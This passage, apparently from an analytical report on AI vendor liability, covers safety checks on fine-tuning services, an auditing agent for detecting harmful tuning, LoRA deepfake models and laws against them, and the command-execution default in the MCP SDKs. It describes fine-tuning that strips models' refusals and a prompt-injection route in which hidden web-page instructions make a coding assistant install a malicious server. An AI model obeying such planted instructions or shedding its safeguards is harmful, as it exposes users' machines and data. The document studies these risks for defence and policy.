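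Their results show that a customer's examples are a poor guide to what the tuned model will do, and that a narrow test can miss how the model has changed. Much of the earlier research relied on eight short questions, and models trained on insecure code scored zero on these even though their discriminatory answers had increased. Deceptive answers became more common in all eight models, though only trivially in Qwen's case, and deception is not among OpenAI's 13 test categories or Microsoft's four.

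### Three points at which a vendor can check

Before training starts, Microsoft scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company does not store training data for these evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidential files, but it leaves Microsoft with less evidence of what a customer was building if someone later asks what the company had reason to know.

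Screening can't catch data that looks harmless, such as the 10 examples in Qi's study, so both companies also test the tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and measures how often it produces content in the same four categories. OpenAI tests for 13 categories, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Both companies block a model that fails too often and tell the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests a partly trained model if a customer wants to use it after pausing a job.

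Testing can reveal effects that nobody could see in the data, but some models misbehave only in circumstances that the tester doesn't know to try. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent that reads the training data, questions both the original and tuned models, and scores the risk. They tried it on five harmless tuning jobs and eight deliberately harmful ones, chosen because they had got past existing defences. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless audits, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful ones, compared with 19.4% when it could only run a standard set of harmful requests.

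Suppose customers run 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent would catch about 56 of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, or about 18 for every malicious job caught. The vendor would need people to review the flagged jobs, or it would have to turn away many honest customers. The true proportion of malicious jobs is unknown, and the 1% rate comes from only 100 audits of harmless models.

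After deployment, Microsoft filters customers' prompts and the model's responses, whether or not they have tuned the model, and monitors use for patterns that suggest a breach of its rules. The filter does not depend on the model's own refusals, so it still works after tuning has weakened them. However, some larger customers can apply to have the abuse monitoring modified.

### Honest customers whose jobs fail

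In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a version of GPT-4.1 mini they had tuned to plan data analyses had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then reran an older job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. Other customers have reported jobs that failed because of an internal error in the safety test.

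Forum posts can't show how often this happens. For most customers the result is probably a delay, and Microsoft doesn't charge for training if it blocks the job. Some businesses could have a more lasting problem. A company building a hate speech filter, for example, needs examples of hate speech in its training data, and a fixed threshold may reject the whole file.

Some of the auditing agent's apparent mistakes arose because harmless training really had weakened a model's safeguards. Blocking such a model is right if the aim is to keep an unsafe homework helper away from children, but wrong if the aim is to catch criminals. Vendors would treat customers more fairly if they distinguished accidental from deliberate weakening. An honest customer needs an explanation and a way to repair the model, while somebody who set out to remove the safeguards should probably lose the account.

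### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retiring products. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

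OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The furniture shop can now describe its style in a paragraph instead of collecting 50 replies. The quoted passages mention neither safety nor misuse, so they give no reason to think the closure was a response to the research on refusals. Developers in a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed without evidence that the company was short of computing power.

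Other companies disagree that fine-tuning is outdated. In Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), published three months before OpenAI's announcement, an engineering manager recommended fine-tuning because prompts don't change a model's underlying behaviour. Sawers notes that Google still offers the service, as does Anthropic through Amazon.

The closure removes one way of misusing OpenAI's models, but also a service with documented checks. Customers who still need a tuned model can go to another hosted service, or train an open-weight model themselves with nobody screening the data or testing the result. Nobody has published figures on where they are going.

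### Tinker and the downloaded model

Tinker schedules its customers' training work, assigns the chips and saves progress, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Customers can choose among open-weight models from several developers, including large Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Since July 2026 they have also been able to tune Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, and anyone can download its weights from Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

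The rules that apply after a download depend on the model. The Qwen licence governs a tuned Qwen model, and Thinking Machines Lab is not a party to that licence. Thinking Machines Lab's own service terms still require customers to use downloaded models lawfully. Inkling has a separate policy, dated 15 July 2026, which covers the weights and any modified version of them.

Under that policy, Thinking Machines Lab forbids people to use Inkling to write content designed to deceive, to pass off its output as human writing, or to track and profile people without authorisation. Users may not remove its safety measures to do something the policy bans. Businesses that build products on Inkling are responsible for their users' compliance and must tell them about known risks. The marketing firm with the invented kettle buyers would break at least two of these rules.

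While a customer's work is on Tinker, Thinking Machines can suspend the account immediately. Most departing customers get 30 days to export their stored work, but those expelled for breaking the rules do not. Once a customer has downloaded the tuned weights, the company can rely only on its contract.

The contract may be open to challenge. On Thinking Machines' Hugging Face page, a user pointed out that the company offers Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any use, but adds a long list of forbidden uses. The user asked the company to clarify the terms or drop the licence. An unaffiliated user has posted a copy of Inkling's weights under the Apache licence alone and says the use policy is not a condition of downloading the copy.

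Under the policy, anyone who accesses the weights agrees to it. Somebody who downloaded them from the unaffiliated copy could answer that they never saw or agreed to it. The company would have a much stronger case against a Tinker customer who had opened an account and accepted its terms. The copy has had little practical effect so far, as Hugging Face recorded 25 downloads in a month.

### What a recipe adds when the alternatives are free

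Vendors that give up control in this way often argue that they add little to what people can already get. Thinking Machines accepts that users can strip out Inkling's refusals, so it tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The argument is stronger for a fine-tuning recipe. LoRA is a public technique, which people also apply to image models, sometimes to make sexual deepfakes. There are plenty of free recipes for language models, so if a vendor withdrew one, a competent fraudster would use another, and the withdrawal would mainly hurt honest developers.

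The argument works less well for a hosted service. Tinker's selling point is that customers don't have to run a cluster of machines. A vendor that advertises how much easier it makes tuning can't persuasively claim that it makes no difference to people who tune models for bad purposes. The difference grows with the size of the model. Many people could tune a small model at home, but Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and very few people own the equipment to train it.

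Comparing each release with what is already available also lets risk accumulate, because every release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If ten vendors in turn each publish something 5% more useful to criminals than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, yet the tenth product is 63% more useful than whatever existed at the start. Thinking Machines partly allows for this. It says that a release is not justified merely because it doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities, and it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation would make harm easier.

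The company presents hosted fine-tuning as a safer stage between answering prompts and releasing weights, since the provider can monitor customers and revoke access. With Tinker, those safeguards apply only until the customer downloads the tuned model.

In an aiding-and-abetting case, free alternatives might make a vendor's help look less substantial. But they would be a poor excuse for serving a customer the vendor knew was tuning a model for fraud, just as rival bidders were a poor excuse for the companies bidding for the Golden Shield.

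The availability of free alternatives is also irrelevant to customers who weaken a model by accident. The school building a homework helper will probably follow whatever recipe it finds, with the vendor's defaults, rather than look for the least safe one. Qi and colleagues found that departing from Meta's recommended settings generally made the loss of refusals worse, and that adding refusal examples to ordinary training data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%. A vendor could easily include such examples in its recipe by default. A criminal could delete them, but would gain nothing that other free recipes don't already provide.

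## Image-model fine-tuning and sexual deepfakes

LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little computing power, can adapt an image model to photographs of one person. It produces a small file that lets the model generate images of that person on request. A shop owner might use pictures of herself this way to make advertisements, while others use pictures of an actress or a former girlfriend to make sexual images of her. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of an identifiable person, and nearly all sexual deepfakes depict women and girls.

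### Who could refuse

Most of the people involved in making and sharing sexual deepfakes never deal with one another. A company trains an image model and publishes the weights, and somebody else publishes a general recipe for LoRA fine-tuning. A hobbyist uses both to make a file that lets the model generate images of one woman, then uploads it to a hosting site, where strangers download it. Other businesses sell "nudification" apps, which need no such file and turn a customer's photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

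| Who acts | What they contribute | What they could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the base model | The ability to draw realistic people | To train on sexual images, or to publish the weights |
| Author of the recipe | A general way to teach the model something new | To use real people as examples |
| Person who tunes the model | The choice of victim | To do it at all |
| Hosting site | Storage, search and an audience | Files depicting real people who haven't consented |
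| App operator | Fake nudes for anyone who pays | Photographs of anyone who hasn't consented |
| Advertising network or app store | Customers | The advertisement or the listing |
| Payment company | A way to get paid | The account |

In the kettle example the vendor did not see the fraud, whereas here the hosting site can see a woman's name on the file, and the app's advertisements describe what it does. But the developer and the recipe's author usually finish their work before anyone has chosen a victim.

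### Counting the downloadable models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the files on two hosting sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, the latter popular with people who tune image models. They used the files' names, tags, descriptions and download figures, and for ethical reasons made no images.

Civitai lets uploaders tag their models, so the researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, four-fifths of them LoRA files, with about 14.9 million total downloads. Uploaders had tagged 6,883 of the models "female" and 99 "male". Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups.

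The tag was generous about who counts as a celebrity. One woman had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

For the second count, the researchers took 15,349 models from both sites with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the model name. Both are popular families of open-weight image models. The researchers left out models that hardly anyone downloaded and judged the rest by hand, using names and descriptions rather than uploaders' tags. Roughly 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted about nine in ten of them.

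Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, seems to have made the problem worse. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month, and by December, 44% of the new Flux LoRA files there depicted identifiable people. Hawkins and his colleagues attribute this to cheaper and better tuning. Many model descriptions mentioned training on as few as 20 photographs, and one video tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes.

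The study has much stronger evidence about likenesses than about sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", and download figures don't show whether people used a model to make pornography. The researchers suspect that uploaders hid sexual purposes to stay within the sites' rules. This is an inference, but a plausible one, since 14 of the 100 most popular models depicted adult-film performers and some descriptions boasted of training on explicit pictures. The count may also miss sexual models because it left out files that people share privately, where uploaders have no site rules to evade.

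Money doesn't explain most of the uploading. Civitai users could tip uploaders in a site currency, but the celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents each. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, while one had shared 975. Banning a few dozen prolific accounts could therefore have removed a good part of the supply.

### What the hosting sites and payment companies did

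At the time of the study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models, none with any mention of consent. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, but the rule applied only to pictures displayed on the site. An uploader could offer a model of an actress, illustrated with a photograph of her in a coat, and anyone who downloaded it could use it to make sexual images of her.

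Civitai did enforce its rule against realistic depictions of children. The researchers found no models designed to produce them, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. A search of names and descriptions would miss disguised models, so some may have been there. Even so, this is evidence that a hosting site can police what people upload.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people. 404 Media reported that the company needed the change to keep negotiating with new payment partners. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway, because the site still allowed adult material. Pressure from payment companies led within weeks to a ban that complaints about consent had not produced. But those companies were judging financial and reputational risk, and they also objected to lawful erotic art.

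Some of the banned files moved to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted more than 5,000 models of real people in July 2025, many of them copied from Civitai. That count isn't comparable to the researchers' 200, which covered only two model families and left out less popular files. But the copying suggests that a ban by one site loses much of its effect if another site accepts the same uploads.

App stores have some of the same power. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind these images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

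### What developers can leave out

A developer can make a base model worse at drawing nudity by removing sexual pictures from its training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the new model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later.

Filtering can also remove child abuse images from training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed child abuse images through LAION-5B, a list of image links that developers had used to train image models. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

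Neither kind of filtering is permanent, because other people can fine-tune a model on the pictures its developer left out. They have to collect the pictures and train the model themselves, so filtering probably stops casual users but not determined ones. Casual users matter a great deal here because they include teenagers who want a fake nude of a classmate but are unlikely to train a model to make one.

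### Suits against app operators

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The suit used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers act against businesses whose practices break other laws. By mid-2025 his office said that ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000.

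Suing the operator of a sexual deepfake app avoids most of the difficulties in this field. The app has one advertised purpose and the company runs it on its own machines for each paying customer, so nobody has to ask whether a general tool has lawful uses. But operators are hard to find, since many hide behind shell companies abroad and a site that closes can reopen under a new name.

In June 2025, Meta sued in Hong Kong to stop Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI "nudify" apps, from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising review. Meta had been paid for the advertisements that got through. It also had a contract with the advertiser and control over the advertisements, advantages that most victims lack when they sue.

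### The EU ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification systems since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not put such a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce the material. The ban also applies if the system's design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not put in reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such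 material.

The second case covers general-purpose products whose makers never intended them to be used to undress people in photographs. These makers can comply by taking precautions. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which explain the rule, list cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The precautions must match the state of the art and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, so a filter that any user can switch off in a minute would presumably not qualify.

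When people defeat the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system. The recital mentions open-source releases as an example.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. That might be less than its profit, so the power to take its product off the market will matter more than the fine.

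NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, but one day after the ban took effect is too soon to judge enforcement. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that lawmakers had rushed the prohibitions and that companies could still export systems that the EU bans at home.

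### Two UK offences

Britain has created separate criminal offences for tools that make child abuse images and tools that make fake intimate images. Both are in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, but only the offence on intimate images is known to be in force.

Under section 72 of the Act, the child abuse offence covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images. Making, possessing or supplying one will carry up to five years in prison. Someone charged with possession or supply will have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. As of late July 2026, the section was not in force and the government had not set a date.

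It is unusual for this area of law to punish possession. Customers of the remote-access tool sellers and the DeCSS publisher did not break the law simply by owning a copy. Punishing possession makes sense for a model tuned to produce child abuse images, because a private owner has no lawful use for it and can make an unlimited number of images with it. Police and regulators have their own defences.

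A company that checks whether its model can produce child abuse images risks committing a crime, because making them is illegal whatever the motive. The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a measure meant to let companies make sure their safeguards work.

Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the maker made it for that use, regardless of what the maker had in mind. The maker has a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it without the depicted person's consent.

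Ministers wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the offence would cover all intimate image generators, including apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people depicted had consented. An app that reliably checked consent would still count as a generator, but its maker could be acquitted under the defence. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence. Since February it has also been a crime for customers to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent.

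### Which links the laws reach

The EU prohibition covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when somebody adds something like a user interface. The British offences cover any "thing", including a program, electronic information or a service. A fine-tuned model file on its own can therefore fall under the British offences but not the EU prohibition.

| Tool | EU ban | UK intimate-image offence | UK child abuse image offence (not in force in July 2026) |
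| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudification app | Prohibited, unless it makes only images to which the depicted person has consented | An offence, unless the operator proves it took all reasonable steps | Only if somebody made or adapted it for images of children |
| Tuned file of a named woman | Probably not covered by itself; a site that runs it for visitors may be | An offence if the name, tags or training pictures point to sexual images; doubtful if not | An offence if somebody tuned it for images of children, and possession is enough |
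| General LoRA recipe | Not an AI system | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Base model | Not covered as bare weights; covered as part of an image generator without adequate safeguards | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Fine-tuned model files are the hardest case. Suppose an uploader offers a model of a television actress, shows her fully clothed, and adds a note asking people not to make nudes. The file contains only her likeness, and the base model generates the nude body. A British prosecutor could correctly say that the file facilitates intimate images, but would have to persuade a jury that the uploader made it for that use. An "nsfw" tag or a username advertising pornography would be strong evidence. Without such evidence, the uploader would probably be acquitted, and the actress would have to rely on the hosting site's rules.

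EU law has an odd gap at the same point. A program that combines the base model with an interface is a system, and loading a ready-made file of the actress takes a few clicks, which is hard to call a significant technical modification. So the program's maker could be responsible for an outcome that depends on a stranger's file, while the stranger might not be a provider at all. Regulators could close the gap by treating the file and the program as one system, but the text doesn't require this.

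British hosting sites have an exemption if they did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it and they removed it promptly after finding out. Like the copyright safe harbour, this has the weakness that a site keeps its protection longer if it never checks its files. Ignorance can also be a weak excuse. On Civitai, uploaders had put the old "Celebrity" tag on 34,439 models, and staff could have found them all by searching for the tag.

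### "A general tool cannot know"

Developers of open-source tools answer that their software cannot detect what it is being used for. A recipe for fine-tuning a model on a face from 20 photographs works the same way whether a shop owner uses self-portraits or a man uses pictures of his former girlfriend, and nothing in the pictures shows whether she agreed. Any rule that held the recipe's author responsible for the second use would also take the recipe away from portrait artists, film studios and people restoring family photographs.

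The author of a fine-tuning recipe is not responsible for the sexual deepfakes others make with it, because the author never sees the photographs they use, cannot withdraw the code once it is published, and could not check consent even in principle. The new laws broadly accept this. The author does become responsible by illustrating the recipe with an image of a well-known actress in her underwear, since that example would be evidence of purpose, as StreamCast's OpenNap program was in MGM v. Grokster.

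Black Forest Labs could not know who would fine-tune Flux to depict whom, but that is only a partial defense for the developer of a base model. Since the Oxford study, every developer of an open image model has had good reason to expect that a large share of its fine-tuned versions will be made to depict real women. Under *Taamneh*, that general awareness would count for very little in an American aiding-and-abetting suit. The EU rule depends on what was foreseeable and what the provider did about it, rather than on knowledge of particular users. A developer can filter its training data without knowing anything about its users.

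Filtering sexual images out of training data makes a model less useful to people who draw or study the human body, as the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed. How much abuse it prevents is less certain, since one person can fine-tune the model to restore the missing ability and share the result with everyone. Filtering is worth more if hosting sites refuse such files, because each would-be abuser then has to repeat the work. The developer's and hosting sites' precautions therefore depend on each other, and careful filtering achieves little while a popular site distributes files that undo it.

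The reply fails completely for the hosting site and the app. When a file is named after a woman, the site can tell whose likeness it contains and can ask the uploader for evidence of her consent before publishing it, as Hawkins and his colleagues recommend. This requirement would exclude some harmless fan art. The operator of an app that advertises undressing people already knows what it will be used for.

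## An unsafe default in the Model Context Protocol SDKs

Unlike the operators of nudification apps, some developers expose people's data by accident, because they build on a component that is safe in some uses and dangerous in others and don't notice that their own use is dangerous. In April 2026 the security company OX Security accused Anthropic of publishing such a component in its SDKs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic answered that the SDKs worked as intended.

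### How the local mode starts a program

In MCP, the AI application is the client, and the outside program it uses, such as a calendar or a database, is the server, even if both run on the same laptop. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed. Official SDKs in ten programming languages save developers from writing the connection code.

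The protocol's local mode, called stdio, is for servers on the same computer as the client. Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*, an advisory from another security company, traces how the SDKs handle it:

1. A setting names the program to start and the options to start it with.
2. The client asks the operating system to start that program, which normally gets the same access to the computer as the client has.
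3. The client and the program exchange messages through channels that the operating system provides.

If the program turns out not to be an MCP server, the client reports an error, but by then the program has already run.

This is harmless when only the developer can change the setting. It is dangerous when an application accepts the setting from other people, because anyone who can fill it in can run any program on that computer.

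Suppose a small company builds a booking assistant for dental practices, with a page where staff can connect their own calendar software. The company puts the page on the internet without a login. A thief enters the name of a different program and uses it to copy the patients' records. The company wanted to support more calendars and didn't know it was letting strangers run programs on its machines.

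### What OX Security found

OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source program that let users add their own MCP server. Any command users entered ran on the host computer, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. The researchers first blamed a package by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK.

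OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes several ways attackers could get in. Some applications had settings pages that anyone could open. LangFlow, an agent-building program owned by IBM, gave a session to anyone who requested one, and the researchers found 915 copies on the public internet. Some coding assistants could edit their own MCP settings, so hidden instructions on a web page could make the assistant add a malicious program. In one assistant, Windsurf, this worked without the user's approval.

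The researchers also submitted a harmless test server to 11 public directories, and nine accepted it. That is a fair criticism of the directories, but it has little to do with the SDKs, because someone who installs a malicious program from a directory will run it whatever the SDKs' default is.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a developer who promotes his own rival product, attributes 73 million of the more than 150 million downloads OX reports to Anthropic's Python SDK. Two packages by other developers, LiteLLM and FastMCP, account for 57 million and 22 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package again every time they build a program.

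The figure of about 7,000 public servers comes from a search that found 7,374. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes these as servers on public addresses with the local mode active, which doesn't establish that each would accept a command from a stranger. OX extrapolated from them to an estimated 200,000 exposed installations, which is the weakest of the numbers and the one in most of the headlines.

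The strongest evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers and made more than 30 private reports to software makers. OX counts at least ten resulting entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, but its table of ten products has only nine different entry numbers because two products share one. Three of the ten products had a patch when OX published.

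OX also had something to sell. In the post announcing the flaw, it tells customers that its products now detect it. This is a reason to discount the headline numbers, but not the demonstrations, which the makers of several products confirmed by issuing fixes.

### Anthropic's reply

OX wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. By OX's account, Anthropic answered that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work, that the design was "a secure default", and that checking inputs was the developer's job. VentureBeat notes that the only word Anthropic itself put on record is "expected".

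The reasoning behind the reply is sound for the case Anthropic designed for. The local mode exists to start programs on a person's own computer, and someone who can change that computer's settings can usually run programs on it already. If the SDK allowed only certain commands, an attacker could still hide malicious code inside an approved kind of program.

That argument is much less convincing for software on a public server, where the person filling in the setting and the owner of the computer are strangers. ITPro quotes Anthropic as denying that this was a valid vulnerability, saying that the user has to approve the change to the settings file. LangFlow's page had no approval step, and Windsurf skipped approval.

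LangChain, the FastMCP project, Google and the coding-tool maker Cursor all gave OX similar answers. flyingpenguin takes their agreement as a sign of shallow thinking across the industry. It may equally mean that engineers who know this code consider starting a program to be its normal function, though agreeing with OX would also have given all four extra work.

Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend caution with the local mode. OX's researchers said this "didn't fix anything". The new guidance documents the risk, but a developer in a hurry may never open the security file, and the booking company would have learned nothing about it from the SDK itself.

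The project had recognized part of the danger earlier. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring any client that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it, and the project adopted the requirement. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that clients should run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Both documents leave these protections to client developers.

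### Which default would have been safer

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes two changes to the SDKs. Developers could list complete commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or the SDK could refuse a command that comes from outside unless the developer sets a flag with "unsafe" in its name.

Flowise's developers, who make another agent-building program, followed Anthropic's recommendation by permitting only certain programs and removing special characters. OX got past the filter in one step because one of the permitted programs could start others. This weakens Anthropic's position, since it shows that a competent team can try to check inputs and fail. But one of OX's suggestions, building a list of permitted programs into the SDK, would have failed in the same way. Listing whole commands, including their options, is safer.

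The flag would help developers who don't realise what they are exposing, but it would do less for those who want the feature. GPT Researcher offered custom servers on purpose, so its developers would probably have switched the flag on to make them work, though they would have had to type the word "unsafe" to do so.

### Package installers and other programs that run commands

The best argument against OX is in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), by Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of ARMO, which also sells security products. He accepts OX's research but objects that much ordinary software reads a command from a settings file and runs it. The JavaScript package installer npm runs commands that a package's author has written into the package, which a worm used in late 2025 to spread through at least 795 packages. Jupyter, a program that data scientists use, has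 started programs named in a settings file since about 2015.

Hirschberg thinks the useful question is how firmly each program asks permission. He rates direnv, a small developer tool, strong because it asks again whenever the file changes. He puts MCP in Cursor or Anthropic's desktop application in the middle because the user approves each server once and restarts the client. He rates npm weak, and he found no request for permission for some settings in Microsoft's code editor.

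This shows that OX singled out Anthropic for a common practice, but not that the practice is safe, and Hirschberg doesn't claim that it is. He argues that these programs were all designed on the assumption that a person would read the file before anything ran it, and that AI agents that edit files have made the assumption false. He would like MCP and the others to copy direnv. His comparison is mostly with software on a developer's own machine, so it fits the coding assistants better than the booking company's public web page.

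### Changes since the report

Anthropic transferred governance of the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, a month before OX first wrote to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic still maintains the reference SDKs, so it could still change the default after the transfer.

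The default has not changed. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), from the protocol's July revision, still has the client start the server and sets no limit on the command used to do so. According to MCP Playground, a website for testing servers, the SDKs remain unpatched. The project's security policy now states that the local mode "is not a sandbox" and that anyone running servers with reduced permissions must enforce the isolation themselves. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from March as equating the local mode with "arbitrary local binary execution".

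### Negligence

The booking company didn't intend to wrong anyone, and Anthropic never dealt with the thief, so the patients' better claim is that Anthropic itself was careless.

In US law, a person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, owe a duty to the person harmed, and cause the harm. Judge Learned Hand put the test for reasonable care as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

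*B* < *P* × *L*

After January 2026 Anthropic could hardly have called the harm unforeseeable. It could point to its warnings, to the booking company's decision to leave the page open, and to npm and Jupyter as examples of common practice, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs lost even though few tugs then carried the radio receivers that would have warned of a storm. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have lagged behind in adopting an available device.

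The thief's free choice to steal is also a poor defence for someone who left out a precaution against theft, because theft is the risk that made leaving it out careless.

The patients face a different obstacle, because many US courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or damage to property. A patient who pays for credit monitoring after the theft might recover nothing, however careless the vendor was. The SDK's licence is less of an obstacle, since the patients never accepted it.

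### Design defect and the component-parts rule

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of US law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. OX's flag is the obvious alternative. Anthropic would answer that developers who wanted the feature would have switched the check off, so the patients would have to show that this developer would probably have left it on.

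These rules don't fit software neatly, because the *Restatement* describes a product as something tangible. Some judges apply them to software anyway. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a suit by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the chatbot app in that case as a product to the extent that the mother's claims concerned its design.

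The rules can also apply to free products, because they cover businesses that distribute products, including those that give something away to promote another part of their business. A company that publishes an SDK partly to get people to use its paid models could be covered, but a volunteer probably would not be.

The component-parts rule is the vendor's best defence. Under the *Restatement*, someone who supplies a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in fitting the part into the product and the fitting made the product defective. For example, a company that sells a sound valve is not liable merely because a boiler maker installed it in the wrong place.

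Anthropic would say that its SDK is sound because it starts programs, as its documentation explains, and that the booking company connected it to a public page. The patients would say that the SDK is defective because it lets anyone start programs unless somebody remembers to add a check. The outcome would depend on whether a court thought the SDK should have included that check.

A vendor does not participate in a particular product just by publishing an SDK for everyone, but it can by helping a customer build that product. In *Garcia*, Conway let claims proceed against Google as a component supplier, based on allegations that it substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties later agreed to settle. If Anthropic's engineers had helped the booking company connect its settings page, the component-parts rule would protect Anthropic much less.

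The proposed AI LEAD Act would replace some of this uncertainty with a federal rule. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over unreasonable design or inadequate warnings. An SDK for starting programs may not count as an AI system. If it does, its open-source developers would face the same duties as a company that charges for its software, because the bill appears to have no exemption for free software. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

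### The two EU laws

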